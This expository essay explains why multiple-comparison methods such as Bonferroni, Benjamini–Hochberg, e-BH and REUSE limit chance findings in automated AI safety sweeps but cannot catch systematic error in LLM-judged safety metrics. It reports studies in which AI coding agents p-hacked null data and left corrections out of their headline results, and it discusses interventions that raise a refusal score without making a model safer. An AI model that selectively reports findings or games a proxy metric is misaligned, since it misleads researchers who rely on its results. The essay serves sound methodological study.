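# Why False Discovery Control Cannot Correct Systematic Error in Safety Metrics

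## Safety metrics, automated sweeps and two kinds of error

False discovery control is a family of statistical methods for research that tests many hypotheses at once. If a laboratory tests a thousand drugs, some will do well by luck, and these methods limit the share of accepted results that are flukes. The same problem now arises in AI safety research, because an AI system can propose changes to a language model, make them and score the results with little human help. A single project may therefore test hundreds or thousands of changes and keep the few that score best. However, the score is a proxy for safety, and a change can reliably raise it without making the model safer. False discovery control will not catch this error, because the higher score is not due to chance.

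The *safety property*, or target, is what researchers want to improve, such as a model's honesty once people use it. Nobody can observe this across all the conversations a model will ever have, so researchers compute a *safety metric*, or proxy, from a limited test, often a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about its intended target. A metric can be precise without being valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly definition of unsafe behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Researchers could measure this almost without error, even though the result would be irrelevant to safety.

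### A sweep in five steps

An *intervention* is one candidate change to a model, such as a new set of training examples or a different training objective. The *baseline* is the same model without the change. A *sweep* is a large, automatic set of experiments from which researchers keep the best-scoring interventions. For each intervention it goes through the same steps:

1. Propose the intervention.
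2. Train the model with it.
3. Score the trained model on the safety metric.
4. Compare that score with the baseline's.
5. Keep the intervention if its gain is among the best or clears a statistical threshold.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe one such sweep at Anthropic, where they had AI agents run this loop and collected 1,601 methods.

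The example throughout is an invented sweep of 1,000 training methods meant to make a chat model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing site. The test set holds 400 harmful requests, each using a trick, such as role-play, that tends to get past the model's refusals. Every trained model answers all 400, and an *LLM judge*, a second language model with grading instructions, marks each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The safety metric is the percentage of answers marked as refusals. The baseline model scores 50, so a method whose model scores 56 shows a change of 6 percentage points. The safety property is that the model refuses harmful requests from its real users and gives them no usable help.

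### Notation

The observed change in the score has three parts:

X = θ + b + ε

Each intervention in the sweep has its own value of every quantity in this equation.

| Symbol | Name | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| m | number of interventions | 1,000 training methods |
| n | number of test items | 400 harmful requests |
| X | observed change | the method's judged refusal rate minus the baseline's |
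| θ | safety effect | the change in the share of harmful requests that the model truly refuses in deployment |
| μ = θ + b | metric effect | the change in the judged refusal rate, given unlimited requests and training runs |
| b = μ − θ | systematic error | the gap between the metric effect and the safety effect |
| ε = X − μ | sampling noise | the luck of these 400 requests, these answers and this training run |

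For a single intervention, b is also its *proxy–target divergence*.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The word "unlimited" in the definition of μ makes the metric effect a generalized difference in this sense. But μ still depends on the same judge and the same sort of question, so even an endless supply of such questions, scored by that judge, would not turn it into θ.

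The subtraction μ − θ makes sense only if both effects are in the same unit. In the running example both are percentage points of harmful requests refused, but a judge's errors can still shrink the measured effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper on when a company may release a change to an AI product on test scores alone, considers a judge that passes 90 per cent of good answers and fails 95 per cent of bad ones, whichever version of the system produced them. Every true gain is then measured at 0.85 of its size (0.90 + 0.95 − 1). Without rescaling, a real improvement of ten points is measured as 8.5 and b is −1.5 points, even though this judge would rank the interventions correctly. Other targets share no unit with the metric. For example, there is no agreed conversion between points on an honesty benchmark and honest behaviour over a year of deployment,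 so b cannot be given a size until someone sets one.

An accepted intervention helps if θ is above zero, and the sign of θ does not depend on the unit of measurement. Schultzberg's decision rule likewise treats releasing a change as a mistake if its real effect is zero or negative, however good the test score. The problem cases are therefore interventions with μ > 0 and θ ≤ 0. When μ and θ are on a common scale, this happens exactly when 0 < μ ≤ b.

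### The flicker and the two kilos

A bathroom scale can have both kinds of error at once. Suppose it reads two kilos heavy and its readings also vary randomly by about a kilo either way. A person who weighs 70 kilos might see 71.3, then 72.9, then 72.1. Averaging four readings halves the typical random error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to about a tenth of a kilo. But averaging doesn't remove the two-kilo error, so the average settles near 72. Anyone who trusts the narrow spread becomes more confident in a wrong weight.

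The JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement terms defines systematic error as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when a measurement is repeated. It can be corrected where it is known. Someone whose home scale always reads two kilos too high can subtract two after comparing it with a good scale at the doctor's. Without that comparison, they cannot tell from the home readings that anything is wrong.

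In a sweep, the random error ε has several sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise from prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 400 equally suitable requests would have been a little easier or harder to refuse. Prediction noise arises because the model can generate a different answer each time it receives the same request. Training also contributes, since repeating the same method with another random seed yields a slightly different model. More questions, more answers per question and more training runs each reduce the corresponding part of ε.

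The *standard error* of a yes-or-no score is the typical size of its chance deviation. For a refusal rate p on n requests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 percentage points when p = 0.5 and n = 400. For the difference between two unrelated scores of this kind, it is √2 times as large, or about 3.5 points. Giving both models the same requests reduces this noise, because similar models tend to fail on the same ones. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and arrived at the rule of thumb that, on many tests, the noise in a paired difference is about the same as the noise in a single score. By this rule, the standard error of the difference in the running example is about 2.5 points, not counting random variation between training runs.

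Careful design can reduce ε substantially. On HumanEval, a programming test of only 164 questions, Wang calculates that one model must lead another by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish the lead from chance. Giving both models the same questions and averaging scores over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), had already urged developers to publish standard errors and paired differences with their scores. The methods for reducing ε are therefore well understood, though developers don't always use them.

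The scale analogy needs one amendment. Someone who weighs herself before and after a diet can ignore the scale's two-kilo error because it cancels in the difference. A sweep compares each model with a baseline, so constant errors cancel in much the same way. The error that remains is b. It arises because the intervention changes the conditions of measurement as well as the thing being measured, as if the second weighing took place on a thick carpet.

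LLM judges are prone to systematic error. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a model may format its refusals differently from its compliant answers, and that a judge sensitive to style will then make systematic scoring errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. It also compares four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to harmful requests and finds that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

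That figure is probably worse than a sweep would encounter across a whole benchmark. The human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify, and all four judges date from 2024. The result more likely to generalise is that judges that had agreed closely with humans in earlier validation did much worse when the style of the answers changed, and training methods often change it.

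Systematic error can also come from the requests used to test a model. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they rated one a clear violation of the policy in question, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A method that teaches a model to refuse such requests raises the metric without protecting anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues also point to growing doubt about whether refusal is a good definition of safety, which even a flawless judge would not resolve.

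### Testing against chance

Researchers guard against ε with hypothesis tests. The *null hypothesis* is the claim being tested. In a sweep, it is usually that the metric effect is zero or negative (μ ≤ 0). *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) calls this form one-sided.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. When the null hypothesis is μ ≤ 0, one calculates the p-value at μ = 0, the hardest case to rule out. A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range from a procedure whose ranges, over many valid uses, would contain the true effect (here μ) 95 per cent of the time. In the running example, a change of 6 points with a standard error of 2.5 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008 and an interval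 from 1.1 to 10.9 points.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) explains that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.008 therefore does not mean there is a 0.8 per cent chance that the method does nothing, although people often read it that way. The statement also lists measurement quality among the factors researchers have to weigh alongside the p-value. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value indicates a poor fit between the data and the whole set of assumptions, but does not identify which assumption is at fault.

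Suppose that one of the thousand methods trains the model to open its answers with an apology. On an extra 6 per cent of requests, the judge misclassifies the apology as a refusal, although the model helps exactly as it did before. Then θ = 0, b = 6 and μ = 6. With 400 requests, this method may or may not pass a strict test. With 40,000 requests, the standard error falls to a quarter of a point, X is close to 6, about 24 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is extremely small.

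The statistics are correct, because the metric effect really is positive. A *multiple-comparison procedure*, which tightens the standard of evidence to allow for the number of hypotheses, would require a smaller p-value from each of the thousand methods. With enough requests, the apologetic method could meet any such threshold. The procedure addresses only ε, but whether the surviving methods make the model safer also depends on b.

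## What multiple-comparison procedures correct

A test at the 5 per cent level passes a useless intervention one time in twenty. Suppose none of the 1,000 training methods in the running example changes the judged refusal rate, so that μ = 0 for all of them. About 50 will still have a p-value below 0.05. With a standard error of 2.5 points, each of these shows a gain of at least 4.1 points, and its score looks no different from that of a method that works.

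Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, makes the same calculation for an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. About a hundred would look significant even if none were true. In a simulation with that many hypotheses, a fixed 5 per cent threshold gave a false discovery rate of 41 per cent.

From here on, *accepting* an intervention means rejecting its null hypothesis that μ ≤ 0. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 methods raise the metric by 6 points and the other 900 do nothing. A fixed 5 per cent threshold accepts about 78 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, so more than a third of the accepted methods do nothing. This happens even though every p-value is correct, because the threshold only limits how many of the useless methods are accepted. A researcher looking at the results wants to know what share of the accepted methods are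 useless.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error equally among the tests. Researchers running m tests accept an intervention only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the error they will tolerate for the whole sweep. The chance of at least one fluke, called the *familywise error rate*, cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × α/m = α. This bound holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

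For 1,000 methods and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00005, and a method needs a gain of 9.7 points on 400 requests to meet it. A method that really adds 6 points to the metric has only about a 7 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. More data can restore the lost *power* (the chance of detecting a real effect). If the noise from training runs is negligible, using roughly 1,550 requests would raise that chance from 7 to 80 per cent.

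### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Often nobody needs a sweep to be free of flukes. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where a few false leads do little harm but too many would clog the confirmatory trials that follow. They proposed controlling the share of false leads instead. If R is the number of accepted hypotheses and V the number of false ones among them, then

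FDR = E[V / R], counting V/R as 0 when R = 0,

where E[ ] stands for the average over repetitions of the whole experiment. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the false discovery rate to tolerate, q.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank i its own threshold, i × q/m.
4. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
5. Accept the interventions at ranks 1 to k. If no p-value meets its threshold, accept none.

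Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values, with q = 0.05:

| Rank i | p-value | Threshold i × 0.005 | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | no |

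The largest rank that meets its threshold is 5, so the researchers accept the top five, including rank 3, which misses its own threshold. They would have accepted seven with no correction and only two with Bonferroni, whose threshold here is 0.005.

The sliding threshold limits the estimated share of false positives among the interventions that pass. If all ten interventions were useless, a cut-off of 0.025 would let through 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 of them on average. Five interventions passed, and 0.25 is 5 per cent of five. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure finds the highest cut-off at which this estimated share stays within q. They apply it to a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes. Three of the trial's findings are significant under the Bonferroni correction, and the new procedure adds a fourth, a fall in deaths in hospital with a p-value of 0.0095.

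In the sweep with 100 effective and 900 useless methods, the rules compare roughly like this, if the tests are independent:

| Rule | Gain needed (points) | Effective methods accepted | Useless methods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 4.1 | 78 | 45 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 9.7 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | 7.4 | 28 | 1.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 6.5 | 42 | 4 |

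"Effective" here means effective on the metric.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of useless interventions. This limit applies to the average over many sweeps, so the share of flukes among accepted interventions may be higher in any one sweep. If every intervention is useless, any acceptance makes that share 100 per cent, so the average can stay at 5 per cent only if 95 in 100 such sweeps end with no acceptances.

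The procedure can't sort the p-values until it has all of them, so it doesn't suit a system that decides on each intervention as the result comes in. Online methods solve this by keeping a running budget of allowable error. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores some. Sargsyan builds one of these methods, LORD, into the software that runs the experiments, so that every test is counted against the budget. In one illustration, a p-value of 0.048 fails because the threshold is 0.0025. In the simulation where the fixed threshold gave a false discovery rate of 41 per cent, LORD held the rate near 1 per cent. The target was 5 per cent, so LORD was stricter than necessary and presumably missed some real discoveries.

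### Valid p-values and uncounted tests

These procedures assume that the p-values are valid, meaning that for an intervention with no effect, the chance of a p-value at or below any level x is at most x. Sargsyan considers AI-written code that trains a model on the data reserved for testing it, which produces p-values that are far too small. Sargsyan writes, "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value." The remedy in that case is to run the generated code in an environment where the test data are physically absent.

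An agent can also invalidate a p-value without improper access to the test data, by looking at the results before deciding which analysis to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme, with 2,000 participants and outcomes such as earnings, debt and health after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They then gave each dataset to an AI coding agent and asked for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study.

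An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 per cent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent. The agents were under some pressure to find a result because they were asked for something compelling. That pressure is ordinary, though, and they were also told to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

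The agents often noticed the problem and corrected for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues give three reasons why this does not work. One is that a Bonferroni-type correction limits errors across a whole family of analyses, which is different from limiting them for the analysis the agent picked. The correction can be too strict for an analysis the agent would have chosen anyway and too lenient for one the agent reports only when the result looks good.

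A more basic problem is that nobody fixed the family of tests in advance. The agents count the tests they ran, and that number depends on the data. When applied to a well-known study of minimum wages in American fast-food restaurants, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications, and its correction raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any effect and ran the agent 200 times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. A proper family would also include the analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different, which the log of a single run doesn't contain.

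Their last reason is practical. GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58 per cent of its significant findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but no agent returned a corrected p-value as its headline result.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on many random subsamples of the data. If it picks the same analysis far more often when that analysis looks favourable, the researcher multiplies the p-value by the ratio. On the simulated trial the median multiplier was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.002 would become 0.038. The correction reduced false positives to about 5 per cent, but it required 640 further agent runs for each finding and assumes that the agents describe their analyses truthfully. In a sweep, the software can log every intervention, so m need not depend on the agents' descriptions. But the recorded m is too small if the agents try variants outside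 the log or choose among several metrics after seeing the scores.

### Dependence and e-values

The tests in a sweep are also not independent, because every method is tested on the same 400 requests and compared with the same baseline model. If the baseline happens to score two points too low, all 1,000 observed gains are two points too high.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, restate the required condition, called *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, a small p-value for one useless intervention must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Positively correlated, normally distributed gains satisfy this condition. The share of flukes, averaged over sweeps, then stays within q, but a sweep with an unlucky baseline may accept dozens of flukes while most other sweeps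 accept none.

Other designs break the condition, such as those that also compare the methods with one another, because a lucky score for one method raises some differences and lowers others. For p-values with arbitrary dependence, the standard correction is to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests, so researchers who want to keep the false discovery rate within 5 per cent must run the procedure at 0.67 per cent.

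*E-values* can avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number E, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that cannot make money on average if that hypothesis is true. If the bet pays 20 pounds, either the null hypothesis is false or something with a probability of at most 1 in 20 has happened. Large e-values are therefore evidence of an effect.

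In the running example, a researcher might bet in advance on an improvement of 6 points. The e-value is then the likelihood of the observed gain if μ = 6, divided by its likelihood if μ = 0. An observed gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2.5 gives an e-value of about 18. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh data, so they suit experiments that continue for as long as the results look promising.

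The e-BH procedure of Wang and Ramdas sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(kα). Researchers accept the top k. With ten interventions (m = 10) and α = 0.1, the thresholds are 100 for the first rank, 50 for the second, 33.3 for the third and 25 for the fourth. If the four largest e-values are 240, 61, 35 and 12, and the rest are smaller than 10, researchers accept the top three.

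The guarantee holds however the e-values depend on one another. Suppose the procedure accepts R interventions. Each has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αE/m. Each useless intervention it accepts adds 1/R to the share of flukes, so that share is at most the sum of αE/m over all the useless interventions. There are m₀ of these, and each has an e-value that averages at most 1, so the expected share is at most α × m₀/m. This last step doesn't require independence, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

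*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof holds under an even weaker condition, which is that the averages for the useless interventions add up to no more than m. Small violations raise the limit on the false discovery rate only slightly. Wang and Ramdas show that if the e-values of useless interventions average 1.3 instead of 1, a target of 10 per cent becomes at most 13 per cent.

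The drawback of e-BH is lower power. One standard conversion turns a p-value into the e-value 0.5/√p. For the smallest of the ten p-values in the earlier table, this gives an e-value of 25, but the first rank requires 200 at α = 0.05. No lower rank meets its threshold either, so e-BH accepts nothing where Benjamini–Hochberg accepted five. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically not beat the older procedure when the e-values come from p-values in this way. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that in practice the false discovery rate of e-BH is often much lower than the target, and that this has held back its use.

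### Searching for patterns in a model's behaviour

The tests in an automated search for a model's habits have the kind of complicated dependence that e-BH tolerates. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models. They set five tasks, two on text and three on images, such as finding the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or finding when an image generator draws cats of one colour more often than others.

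The searching models first worked unaided, using five methods, none of which ran a statistical test. The crudest method was to ask the target model about its own habits, and the most elaborate was an investigator that kept a research log and used it to plan new queries. Averaged over the tasks, the false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so at the upper end hardly any of the reported patterns were real.

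Madras and colleagues then added e-BH to the same methods. They used half of the queries to find hypotheses and half to test each one on fresh outputs, with a target false discovery rate of 0.1. On the text tasks, the false discovery rate fell to 0.02 or less for every method. On the image tasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 to 0.19, and they suggest that some of the excess over the target comes from hypotheses worded too loosely to check properly. With the same number of queries, the methods made 36 per cent fewer true discoveries on average with e-BH than without it.

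Part of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses before the search begins. A researcher who allows for 30 hypotheses but tests only 10 has demanded three times as much evidence as necessary. The paper's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep that number from depending too closely on the evidence, the standard version shows the searching model only a coarse grade for each hypothesis, never the outputs. It also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches of queries. DISCO made about 7 true discoveries per run on both the text and the image tasks, compared with a little over 4 for a comparable method with a fixed number. DISCO's measured false discovery rate was about 0.01 or lower.

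These results depend on what counts as true. No list of a model's real habits exists, so Madras and colleagues count a discovery as true if it replicates. The same model that ran the search generates 100 or so new queries from the wording of the hypothesis, automated raters score the answers, and the pattern must show up again. This catches flukes well, but not faults that both measurements share. One task looks for topics on which a model answers without using any word from a list of hedging words. If the model expresses its doubts in words that are not on the list, the discovery will replicate even though the model is still hedging. The guarantee covers the expected score under the chosen scoring rule, which here is the share of answers without a listed word. Madras and colleagues treat validity as a separate problem, warn that a pattern may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts,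 and leave the question to future work.

### Reusing one benchmark

A sweep that learns as it goes raises a further difficulty. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study systems that improve themselves in rounds. In each round a language model proposes several changes to the current system, an evaluator scores them on a fixed set of tasks, and a change that does well enough becomes part of the system. They call this a promotion, and a promotion is false if the new system is no better than the old one on the whole population of such tasks. False promotions have three sources:

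- **Within-round selection:** the best of several candidates is likely to be one that had good luck on these tasks.
- **Repeated testing:** over many rounds, some test will eventually go wrong.
- **Adaptive dependence:** later candidates build on what the proposer learned from earlier scores on the same tasks.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for selection and repetition. Adaptive dependence is harder to correct, because an ordinary test is valid only if nobody used the test data to design the candidate. Suppose the proposer sees which of the 400 harmful requests still get through and writes training examples aimed at those. After a few rounds, the candidates handle these 400 requests better than harmful requests in general. Only testing on fresh requests would reveal this error.

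In REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, the proposer receives no scores or individual results, only which candidate was promoted, if any. With eight candidates, each round has nine possible answers, so one can count every possible history of answers. The evaluation set influences the candidates only through these answers, so within any given history each comparison is an ordinary valid test. REUSE therefore accounts for adaptive dependence by correcting for all the tests in all possible histories, including those that never happened.

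If p promotions have occurred before round t and each round has K candidates, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds. The error budget for one comparison is

δ = α × 1/[t(t+1)] × 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] ÷ [C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

The two fractions after α divide the budget among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. The extra factor of K corrects for choosing among the candidates within the round. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the budget for a comparison is 0.0016 in round 1 and about 10⁻¹⁴ in round 50 after three promotions.

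The improvement needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ. By the paper's formula, on 2,000 tasks where the old and new systems disagree on a tenth of them, the smallest reliably detectable improvement rises from about 2.7 points in round 1 to about 5.7 points in round 50, although the error budget is a hundred billion times smaller by then.

The experiment used an ordinary machine-learning problem, predicting one type of forest cover from a public dataset. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a classifier for 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues ran each rule 30 times and measured real improvement on 50,000 examples that no rule ever used. With 2,000 evaluation examples they found:

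| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Elite (population-based search) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Uncorrected 5% test each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The 89 false promotions under Elite are 20.7 per cent of its promotions, the highest share of any rule. REUSE and Bonferroni had none. Because Bonferroni ignores adaptive dependence, the experiment does not show that adaptive dependence causes false promotions that an ordinary correction would miss. Compared with Bonferroni, REUSE adds a proof that covers the reuse, and it makes much faster progress on the small evaluation set, probably in part because it uses more of its budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 evaluation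 examples, Bonferroni nearly caught up, at 6.90 points against 7.19 for REUSE.

False promotions also did less harm here than one would expect from how many there were. The rule that always took the best candidate achieved as large a real improvement as REUSE, and the reused examples overstated that improvement by only 0.43 points. Individual promotions may matter more in a safety sweep, because researchers who want to publish a method or use it elsewhere need to know that the particular change works.

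The REUSE guarantee is stricter than false discovery control. With probability at least 1 − α, *every* promotion in the run is a real improvement. Sun and colleagues define improvement through V(A), the expected score of system A on a task drawn at random from the population. In the running example, the metric effect μ is the difference in V between a method's model and the baseline. REUSE could therefore promote the apologetic method even though θ is zero, and the promotion would count as a real improvement under this definition.

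## Why the guarantee covers the metric and not the safety property

False discovery control limits only the mistake of rejecting a true null hypothesis. In the running example, the null hypothesis is μ ≤ 0, which does not involve the safety effect θ. In the false discovery rate, E[V/R], V therefore counts only accepted interventions with μ ≤ 0. The apologetic method, whose apologies the judge mistakes for refusals, has θ = 0 but μ = b = 6. Its null hypothesis is false, so accepting the method is a correct discovery and adds nothing to V. A sweep can accept any number of such methods and still control its false discovery rate.

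The same reasoning applies to harmful interventions. If a method lowers the true refusal rate by 3 points and the judge overestimates its effect by 5 points, then μ = 2, and accepting the method again counts as a correct discovery.

The word "safety" can hide this limit. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present TRUST, a method for AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. They adapt the false discovery rate into a "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted updates that reduce performance by more than a tolerated amount. They call this rate the "core safety criterion" and describe controlling it as a "statistical safety guarantee". But they define performance as the expected score on a population of tasks, and their experiments use question answering, reading comprehension and programming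 tasks.

Under the paper's settings and its assumptions about reused test data, the theorem guarantees that on average at most 30 per cent of accepted updates lower the score by ten points or more. The results were much better, with only 2.8 per cent of accepted updates failing to improve the score on held-out tasks, against 45.6 per cent for a rule that accepted any higher validation score. TRUST therefore protects well against performance loss, which can reasonably be called safety, but it gives no assurance that the updated agent is less likely to do harm.

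Sun and colleagues distinguish the two ideas. They list safety among the secondary metrics that a future version of REUSE might control. That version would guarantee improvements in the expected safety score, which is another metric effect with its own systematic error.

### A sweep of 1,000 interventions

The two error rates can differ widely. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 training methods make the model refuse more harmful requests and raise the metric by 6 points. Another 150 raise the metric by 6 points only because the judge overrates the resulting models' answers, as with the apologetic method. The remaining 750 change neither safety nor the metric.

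Researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5 per cent. They use about 875 requests, enough to give each of the 250 methods with a positive metric effect a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. At a p-value cut-off of t, they accept about 225 of those methods and 750t of the others. The procedure sets t to the highest value at which 1,000t is at most 5 per cent of all acceptances, or about 0.012.

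| Type of method | Number | θ | μ | Accepted | Status under the null μ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 100 | above 0 | 6 | 90 | correct discovery |
| Metric-only | 150 | 0 | 6 | 135 | correct discovery |
| Inert | 750 | 0 | 0 | 9 | false discovery |

The researchers accept about 234 methods. Nine are flukes, so the false discovery rate is about 4 per cent, which is within the limit. But 144 of the 234 do not improve safety, so the safety false discovery rate is about 62 per cent.

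A stricter level barely helps. At level q, the procedure keeps inert methods to 0.75q of the acceptances, and the rest are safer and metric-only methods in the ratio 100 to 150. The safety false discovery rate is therefore 0.6 + 0.3q. Moving from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lowers it from 61.5 to 60.3 per cent, and no choice of q brings it below 60. More data doesn't help either, because it raises the power to detect both safer and metric-only methods. With unlimited data, the researchers would accept all 250 of these methods and about ten inert ones by chance, and the rate would still be about 62 per cent.

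The metric-only methods also make it easier for other methods to pass, because the procedure's cut-off rises with the number of acceptances. If those 150 methods had been inert, the cut-off would have been about 0.004, and a method would have needed a gain of 4.4 points to pass instead of 3.8.

The 60 per cent figure depends on the assumed 150 metric-only methods. With only 10 of them for every 100 safer ones, the floor would be 9 per cent, and about five for every 100 would use up a 5 per cent allowance even if there were no chance findings. The calculation also assumes that all gains are the same size. A strict threshold on limited data would remove more of the spurious gains if they were usually smaller than the real ones, and more of the real gains if the spurious ones were usually larger.

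Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenCAR*, derive the general relation in work on recommender systems. Their problem is to choose items, such as films, that will still suit a user after circumstances change. Nobody can observe this directly when making the recommendation, so they have a language model label items as suitable or unsuitable, and they use Benjamini–Hochberg to limit the share of selected items that the label marks as unsuitable. They then prove a bound on the share that really is unsuitable. Translated to a sweep, it reads

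safety false discovery rate ≤ q + E[share of accepted interventions with μ > 0 and θ ≤ 0].

In the example, q is 5 per cent and the added term is 135/234, or 58 per cent. The bound is therefore 63 per cent, and the actual rate is 62 per cent. q limits only the flukes, while the added term depends on the metric and the interventions in the sweep.

This added term is zero if every intervention with θ ≤ 0 also has μ ≤ 0. This condition allows the metric to underrate good interventions but not to show an improvement for useless ones. It is a demanding condition for an LLM judge, and establishing it would require evidence other than the judge's own scores. In tests on five datasets with a limit of 30 per cent, Wang and colleagues found that between 5 and 20 per cent of selected items were unsuitable according to the label. Those results confirm that the procedure works on the label, but they do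 not show how large the added term is.

### More data on the same metric

Researchers with a doubtful result usually collect more data. Suppose a method leaves safety unchanged, but judge error raises its pass rate from 50 to 52 per cent. The two models answer separate sets of test items, and the observed gain happens to be exactly 2 points at every sample size. This is again an illustrative calculation:

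| Items per model | Standard error (points) | One-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval | Chance that such an interval contains θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.19 | −2.4 to 6.4 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.6 to 2.4 | practically nil |

With 1,000 items, the researchers would probably reject the method, which is the right decision for the wrong reason. With 100,000, the result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10¹⁷ tests. The confidence interval is valid for μ, which is 2, at both sample sizes. It is wrong only when read as an interval for θ, and it becomes more likely to miss θ as the sample grows.

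*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same effect with skewed LLM judges. Survey statisticians have long had to deal with this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls it the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and shows how small the fault can be. The error of a sample average is the product of three terms:

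error = ρ_R × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

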